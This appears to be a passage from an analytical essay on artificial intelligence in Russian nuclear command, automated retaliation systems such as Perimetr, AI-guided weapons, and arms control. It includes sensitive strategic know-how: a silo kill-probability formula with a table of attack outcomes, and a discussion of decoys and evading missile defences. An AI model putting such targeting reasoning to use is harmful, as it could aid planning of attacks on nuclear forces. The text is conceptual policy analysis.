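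So Stefanovich chose a good example of what would alarm Moscow, and his wider condition of a rapid worsening of strategic stability has arguably been met. But Russia's known responses have been new missiles and threats against the host countries. In December 2019 Karakayev warned that European states could expose themselves to attack by accepting American missiles (The Baltic Times, *Europe might lay itself open to attack by hosting new U.S. missiles*, 2019). A year later Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was (The Moscow Times, 2020). An upgrade might include more automation, but Putin announced no change in who may order a launch.

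There is no public sign that Russia has delegated launch authority to a machine. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz wrote about automated Russian launch as something that could happen. Both are weak evidence that Russia hasn't delegated this authority, because the Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimetr. Events could not easily have refuted Stefanovich's claim either, because he wrote only that delegation "may once more be a possibility".

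### "Automated" but not "automatic"

Russian officers who have spoken on the subject say that people must stay in control. European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a bibliography drawn largely from Russian military journals, is the fullest guide to their writing. Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes on the bibliography, reports that Karakayev called the system that delivers combat orders automated, meaning that it needs human input, but not automatic, meaning that it would act by itself. The notes also describe a strong consensus among Russian military scholars, including Igor Fazletdinov, that no level of AI should exclude people from control of nuclear weapons.

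Russian practice in missile warning seems consistent with this. According to the same notes, Russian equipment automatically detected a North Korean launch in March 2022, but personnel analysed and confirmed it. This evidence is second-hand. Karakayev's remark concerns the delivery of orders, so it doesn't settle what Perimetr would do if nobody were left to give one.

The engineers have not always shared the officers' view. Ryabikhin recounts that the designers of the Soviet warning satellites planned a visual channel for an operator to assess the missile situation, but later dropped it. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written and checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be in a poor emotional state. In the system he describes, the threat level rises automatically, and the operator can only report this separately and argue that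 the warning should go no further. Someone convinced by the designers' argument about warning could apply it to launch as well.

### The case for automatic retaliation, and against it

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so an attacker might hope to destroy the leadership and its communications before any order goes out. A system that made retaliation certain even then would remove that hope. The United States once had signal rockets, but according to Borrie it never combined them with a system like Dead Hand because it feared an accident.

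*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the study behind their August article, sets out the objections. Software can fail, as when a flight-control program contributed to fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. It can also fail too fast for anyone to step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city would be permanent. Hackers might trigger the system or disable it. Machine learning would add errors that are harder to foresee than those of a rule-based system like Perimetr.

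A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how reliable such a system would have to be. Suppose that without automatic retaliation the chance of a disarming attack is 1 in 5,000 a year, and that automation halves it to 1 in 10,000. If an accidental launch is as bad as an attack, automation reduces the total danger only when

chance of accidental launch per year < 1/5,000 − 1/10,000 = 1/10,000.

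Engineers would need about 30,000 years of accident-free operation to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year. They can test the parts and simulate the whole system, but they would be relying on their own assumptions about what a nuclear crisis looks like.

Perimetr's multiple conditions make an accident less likely. Topychkanov finds it hard to imagine the system going on alert without a nuclear attack, because its sensors must first confirm one. But the conditions are not independent, because a single nuclear explosion near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the links to the leadership at the same time, whether it was the start of an all-out attack, a limited strike or an accident with a Russian weapon. Seismic and radiation readings also don't show who was responsible, though officers in a bunker might at least hesitate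 for that reason.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about a different use, in which a state automates its threats to get its way. Their model is the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, but fear of death would not stop a computer from doing so.

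They tested this with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version people keep the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to such a NATO attack rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second survey of about 1,060 people, with milder wording, again found that automation made the threat more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

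The 117 members of parliament in the third survey reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. The researchers suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates, or thought they could justify retreat more easily to voters. The August article says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That simplifies the results, because the members of parliament were more willing to back down without rating nuclear use as more likely. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to prove to its opponent.

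Unlike the Soviet strategy, this one depends on publicity. Perimetr could reassure Soviet leaders while it stayed secret, but an automated threat can't frighten governments that don't know about it. Russia would therefore have a strong reason to announce any automation it adopted for coercion. Other governments might learn nothing if Russia adopted automation only to guarantee retaliation, which is closer to what Stefanovich describes.

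### Promises of human control

In *Disruptive Technologies*, Stefanovich wrote that American efforts to win support for "meaningful human control" of AI, above all in nuclear command, "ignore the extreme sensitivity of this sphere, and appear rather cynical". As evidence, he says that US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has declared an interest in AI, and that Washington employs private companies to put it to use. He points to Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril that will exchange and process data from military satellites, including early-warning satellites. In a footnote, he adds Israel's Lavender as an example of people approving an AI-assisted system's suggestions.

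The American promise is narrower than Stefanovich implies. In a 2022 joint document for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* reports that in November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither text rules out AI that analyses data for the people who decide. In the 2024 speech Stefanovich cites, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said AI would improve nuclear command but must never make the decisions. One can doubt that this limit will last, but using Lattice to process satellite data doesn't breach it.

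The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and American officials have long avoided it. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its nuclear policy refers to a human in the loop. Stefanovich objects to "meaningful human control", but the phrase is closer to his own concern than the promises Washington has actually made. He had warned since 2019 about the danger that the person in charge would see only a machine's conclusions, and control is hardly meaningful in that case. Lavender is neither American nor nuclear, but it is his best example because it shows how little control a human signature may provide.

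His point about private companies is weaker, because on the same page he hopes that more openness would help start-ups and other non-governmental actors contribute to defence AI. The complaint about sensitivity is stronger. States treat nuclear command as their deepest secret, as Ryabkov's answer shows, so they can't verify each other's pledges. But a pledge doesn't require anyone to reveal codes or procedures.

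According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some form of public commitment to human control, but Russia has not. Russia's 2024 policy on nuclear deterrence says that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't say what happens to that authority if the president is dead. If Perimetr works as Yarynich described, with officers giving the final order, Russia could promise human control without changing the system. If Topychkanov is right that Perimetr can act when nobody answers, Russia would have to remove that capability to keep such a promise. By making no commitment, Russia avoids revealing which account is right, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state may keep its opponents guessing on purpose.

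## AI in missiles and underwater drones, and how rivals read it

After launch, a nuclear weapon may travel for minutes or days without contact with the people who sent it. Stefanovich sees four ways AI could help such weapons: choosing targets, steering hypersonic gliders, getting past missile defences and running underwater drones. These tasks pose real problems, but he mostly infers that Russia is using AI to solve them.

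### What the weapons need AI for

In 2020 Stefanovich thought that machine learning might already be most useful in warfare for targeting. Image-recognition software can identify a missile launcher in a satellite picture, locate it and help find its weak points. Planners can then decide how many warheads to assign to it and how powerful they need to be. The American Project Maven analyses drone footage in much the same way. But his chapter in Topychkanov's volume cites no evidence that Russia uses such software to allocate nuclear warheads.

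Avangard is a glide vehicle that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere after an intercontinental missile carries it up and releases it. Because plasma around the glider interferes with signals, Stefanovich reasons that sophisticated on-board guidance "seem[s] an appropriate solution". Such guidance doesn't have to involve AI. Inertial navigation, which calculates a vehicle's position from its accelerations and turns, has steered missiles without outside signals since the Second World War. Its errors grow with time, so more advanced software could help, but he cites no evidence that Avangard has any. His one source on AI in missile guidance is a 2017 newspaper report about tactical cruise missiles, headlined with a prediction that self-learning ones will appear in 2050.

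A missile defence has to tell warheads from dummies and predict where each is going. Stefanovich suggests that AI could make a dummy behave like a warhead and let a real warhead change course at random. He names no programme that does either. In space, a balloon decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so a simple decoy can work there without software. In the atmosphere, the balloon slows down much faster, and software cannot prevent that unless the decoy also has more mass or an engine. Random course changes need little intelligence, though the warhead must still be able to reach its target.

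Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that needs autonomy because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. In 2019 Stefanovich wrote that it could deliver megaton-class warheads, gather information or lay mines precisely. A year later he played down the "popular belief" that it is a nuclear delivery weapon and emphasized the other tasks. He considers AI useful for all these tasks, but very dangerous if the drones get out of control. His sources cover Poseidon's tests and the submarine that carries it, but not its software.

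The evidence is better for small drones. Stefanovich and Natalia Romashkina wrote the AI chapter of *Strategic Review 2025* (Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues, 2026), an annual review from IMEMO and MGIMO University. They describe Skynode S, a small computer that lets Ukrainian drones find targets by computer vision when jamming cuts off radio and satellite navigation. They are more cautious about nuclear weapons, writing that Russian systems with AI in their on-board controls "may include" Avangard, Poseidon and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik. They cite no source for any of the three.

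Avangard has been in service since December 2019, when its first regiment went on combat duty. Poseidon is further behind. The Russian navy received the first submarine built to carry it, the Belgorod, in 2022. In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched the drone and that its reactor had started up. Romashkina and Stefanovich say only that the new delivery systems are "at various stages of deployment", which leaves open whether Poseidon is on regular duty.

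### Assured retaliation and its price

In his 2019 article, Stefanovich argued that AI helps nuclear forces survive an attack, hit their targets accurately and get past missile defences, and that this should strengthen strategic stability. He relied on the Russian Foreign Ministry's view that stability rests on assured retaliation. Warheads that can evade missile defences give Russia less reason to fire early in a crisis.

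The argument works for survival and for getting past defences, but less well for accuracy. A state that retaliates against cities doesn't need to be very precise. Precision matters most against hardened targets such as missile silos, which an attacker wants to destroy before the missiles leave. A standard approximation gives the chance that one warhead destroys a silo as

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/M)²),

where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and M is the typical miss, meaning that half of all warheads land closer than M. Suppose that R is 100 metres, that every warhead works and that each one's error is independent of the others. An attack on 100 silos would then end like this:

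| Typical miss | Warheads per silo | Silos left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 | 50 |
| 100 m | 2 | 25 |
| 100 m | 4 | 6 |
| 50 m | 1 | 6 |

Halving the distance by which warheads miss their targets achieves as much as quadrupling the number of warheads. Stefanovich has suggested that better hypersonic weapons might allow smaller arsenals, since each target would need fewer missiles. That is true, but each side would also need fewer missiles to disarm the other.

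He recognised part of this problem in 2019, when he wrote that states always treat a rival's new capability as both a threat and something to copy. The 2020 chapter lists the same military gains but does not repeat the claim that they strengthen stability.

Missiles on trucks are harder to attack than silos because they move. Romashkina and Stefanovich think the greatest strategic danger from AI may be that it helps to find nuclear weapons in real time, using data from large constellations of satellites. The attacker also needs a weapon that arrives quickly, because a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by the time an intercontinental missile arrived. Romashkina and Stefanovich cite Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers and Israel's strikes on Iran as evidence that drones activated close to their targets can reach them quickly enough. AI also helps the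 defender detect preparations for an attack and plan patrol routes that avoid known threats.

### Drones that track submarines

Stefanovich held in 2025 that no technology is strictly stabilising or destabilising. Drones that track missile submarines are a good test of that view, because a submarine hidden at sea is usually the part of a nuclear force most likely to survive a first strike.

Romashkina and Stefanovich list the American Sea Hunter, a crewless ship that grew out of a research programme on trailing submarines, among today's autonomous naval systems. Stefanovich says the same machine can either protect a country's ability to retaliate or threaten its rival's. A navy could keep such ships near its own bases to find enemy submarines waiting to follow its missile submarines out to sea, or it could send them after the other side's missile submarines.

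The effect also depends on whom the drones are tracking. According to other parts of *Strategic Review 2025*, the United States always has at least six or seven missile submarines on patrol, and China at least one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that drones know where any given submarine is 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of knowing where all of them are is 90 per cent for one submarine, but for six it is

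0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53,

or 53 per cent. An attacker would have almost an even chance of missing at least one American submarine. The same drones would therefore worry Beijing far more than Washington, although China also has missiles on land.

His claim passes the test, but it doesn't make the technology neutral in practice. There are few innocent explanations for a drone that follows another country's missile submarine across the ocean, and before building one, a government can work out whom it will frighten. Stefanovich isn't always neutral himself. In the 2025 article, he writes that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilising than not, but that new technologies may be extremely destabilising because Washington is determined to keep its advantage in them.

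His most recent summary, the chapter *Nuclear Weapons* in the think tank PIR Center's 2026–2027 yearbook, is gloomier. He notes that AI can make retaliation more certain by improving command and early warning, but also less certain by improving attacks on nuclear forces and helping missile defences recognise decoys. He expects the destabilising effects to be more likely unless the major powers communicate properly.

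### How rivals misread each other

Stefanovich traces many possible mistakes to secrecy. Nuclear powers hide how they command their forces, choose targets and assign warheads, and they are often deliberately ambiguous. Other governments still have to assess Russia's forces, and they can misjudge them. Poseidon is easy to misjudge because a navy that detects one cannot easily tell whether it is gathering information, laying mines or carrying a nuclear warhead. If a government concludes that a rival's progress will soon make its own deterrent useless, it may join an AI arms race. In the worst case, Stefanovich writes, fear of losing the deterrent could lead to nuclear escalation.

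Autonomous weapons could also cause incidents that no government intended. Stefanovich worries about encounters between systems "under different flags", whether or not the states are on good terms. For example, two underwater drones might meet where a missile submarine is patrolling, one instructed to follow unknown objects and the other to stop anything that follows it. If they collided and sank, each navy would know only that its drone had disappeared, and one might suspect that somebody was hunting its submarine. In 2020 he called for research on how large underwater drones might interact, because many countries were developing them and most nuclear powers rely on submarines.

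In the PIR Center chapter, he writes that even when both sides see the same facts, a state can mistake a rival's increased military activity, meant to deter it, for preparation for an attack. He wants governments to make sure the other side has understood such messages, if necessary by "interpreting" them.

Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, bases her argument on misunderstandings of this kind. The title refers to Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist who held that nuclear weapons make states cautious. Zatsepina argues that more AI would not bring more stability under current conditions. Russia and the West don't mean the same thing by deterrence. The Russian term "strategic deterrence" covers continuous military and non-military activity in peace and war, and she describes the Russian approach as more coercive than the Western one. Software that reflects one side's assumptions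 could misclassify the other's signals even when it works as designed. For instance, a program might treat the dispersal of bombers as preparation for an attack when the other side means it as a warning.

Zatsepina bases this on doctrines, leaders' statements and other scholars' work, and makes no claim about what AI Russia has installed. Her description of Russian thinking as inclined towards early escalation also doesn't fit every Russian analyst. Stefanovich wrote in 2019 that Russian nuclear weapons are not meant for limited use, and in the PIR Center chapter he calls the idea of restoring deterrence through limited nuclear use "a terminal stage of the flawed logic". Still, she identifies a weakness in his account, which often treats misperception as a lack of information. If the two sides interpret the same move differently, more information may not help.

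*The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It*, a 2023 article by Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto, compares American and Russian debates. It argues that the effect of AI depends on both what the technology can do and the meaning states give it. Stefanovich made a similar point in 2025 when he said that the perceived scale of a threat is crucial. His evidence about Russian weapons is thin, but that matters less for understanding how rivals react. If Washington believes that Avangard has advanced AI, it may respond to that belief even if the glider uses ordinary guidance.

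If Zatsepina is right, officials and software designers need to learn how the other side understands deterrence. If Nadibaidze and Miotto are right, governments should also be careful how they talk about AI, because boasting about a breakthrough could do harm before any weapon exists.

### Talks, rules and shared terms

Stefanovich wants nuclear modernisation and doctrine, including the role of machine learning, to be a permanent subject of talks between states. Such talks are clearly needed, but their prospects are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. SIPRI's *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security* found little sign at the end of 2025 of negotiations on any framework including China, Russia and the United States. In June 2026 Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Moscow saw some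 signals from Washington but there was no full dialogue on strategic stability, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Four months later Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the absence of any legal framework in this field extremely dangerous, according to RIA Novosti.

Agreements to prevent incidents look more practical. In 2019 Stefanovich called for bilateral agreements of this kind, and for additions to international conventions, to govern encounters between autonomous weapons. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is an existing model. It requires ships to keep clear of one another and bans simulated attacks. States could apply the same rules to crewless ships and aircraft, and each side could see whether the other complied. This would be harder underwater, where he is most worried about missile submarines. A drone that announces its position to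 avoid a collision loses its concealment, which is its main protection. The 1972 agreement also doesn't cover submerged submarines.

Since universal rules are hard to agree on, Stefanovich suggested in 2025 that states could begin with unilateral statements of what they consider acceptable and what would always lead to rapid escalation. His examples include Russia's promise not to be the first to place weapons in space and the American initiative on responsible military use of AI. Governments can make such statements without negotiating, but they can also withdraw them unilaterally, as Russia did with its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles.

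He also proposes a shared glossary of terms such as "artificial intelligence", mainly to help experts in Track II talks. This responds to Zatsepina's concern better than his other proposals do. If Russian officers count rule-based expert systems as AI and American officers think only of neural networks, a promise to keep AI out of a system could mean two different things. Stefanovich admits that a glossary could itself become a problem. Experts would also have to define "deterrence" and "escalation", since agreeing on what AI means wouldn't stop them from reading the same exercise differently.

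In the summary of his September 2026 article, *Стабильная стратегичность*, Stefanovich argues that long-term peaceful coexistence requires legally binding limits on what states may do and with what, as well as knowing other states' real red lines and not crossing them. The summary doesn't mention AI, and such limits would suit weapons better than software. The preface to *Strategic Review 2025* describes AI as unsuited to traditional arms control. In November 2019, for example, Russia showed the Avangard glider to American inspectors under New START. They could count Avangard missiles without learning anything about the code that steered them.

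### Openness, secrecy and verification

In 2025 Stefanovich asked for some transparency about how decisions are split between operators and weapons, and about the procedures for using decision-support systems, including those used in early warning. This seems to conflict with his 2020 observation that nuclear states often avoid openness about command and targeting, and will probably keep doing so as long as they rely on deterrence.

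Governments can reduce the conflict by separating procedures from technical details. Russia could disclose that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack and that an officer must see the data from each. Other governments would then learn that a single software error is unlikely to start a war. But if Russia published the exact readings that trigger an alarm, an attacker could try to stay below them or fake them. Some information is harder to classify. Even the number of people who must approve a step could help an enemy decide whom to kill or cut off first.

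Stefanovich has also become more critical of secrecy. In the PIR Center chapter he argues that transparency, limits and reductions can serve national security as well as military power does. He doubts that a balance based on extreme ambiguity and huge arsenals would last long, especially with many states competing in many fields. This argument is his best answer to the charge of inconsistency, since he can describe secrecy as normal and still think it dangerous. But a state that expects its forces to survive a first strike can be more open than one that depends on hiding them, so the states with most to fear from a first strike may be the last to agree to transparency.

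Checking what states disclose would be even harder. In Track II talks in 2020 and 2021, American and Russian non-governmental experts discussed a closely related problem, cyber threats to nuclear weapons. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) presents the resulting proposals and warns that reliable verification of any agreed measures "may be very difficult, or even impossible". The same applies to promises about AI, because operators could replace a program hours after inspectors examined it. To rule that out, inspectors would need lasting access to the systems that nuclear states guard most closely.

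NTI still recommends sharing information and agreeing on guidelines for responsible behaviour where strict verification is impossible. Such measures can reduce honest mistakes, but they give little protection against a government that intends to deceive. Steps that are useful even without trust are therefore a sensible place to start. Romashkina and Stefanovich mention proposals for stronger emergency communications between nuclear states. Even if the answer may not be entirely honest, a working hotline lets a government ask about a lost drone before its military acts on the worst explanation.

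### AI and the making of weapons

Stefanovich told RIA Novosti in September 2026 that AI could make it considerably easier to build weapons of mass destruction. He said it can optimise the process but cannot replace testing or a proper corps of scientists and engineers.

In the PIR Center chapter, Stefanovich writes that new technologies might help to design nuclear weapons, that 3D printing might produce some of their parts, and that simulations might reduce the need for test explosions. The last point is slightly at odds with his remark that AI can't replace tests, but simulations are only as good as the data behind them. Russia and the United States can check theirs against records of hundreds of past nuclear explosions, while a newcomer has none. A newcomer would still have to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, which takes large facilities and years of work. In the same chapter, Stefanovich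 says he is even more concerned about the spread of conventional weapons that can strike deep inside another country.
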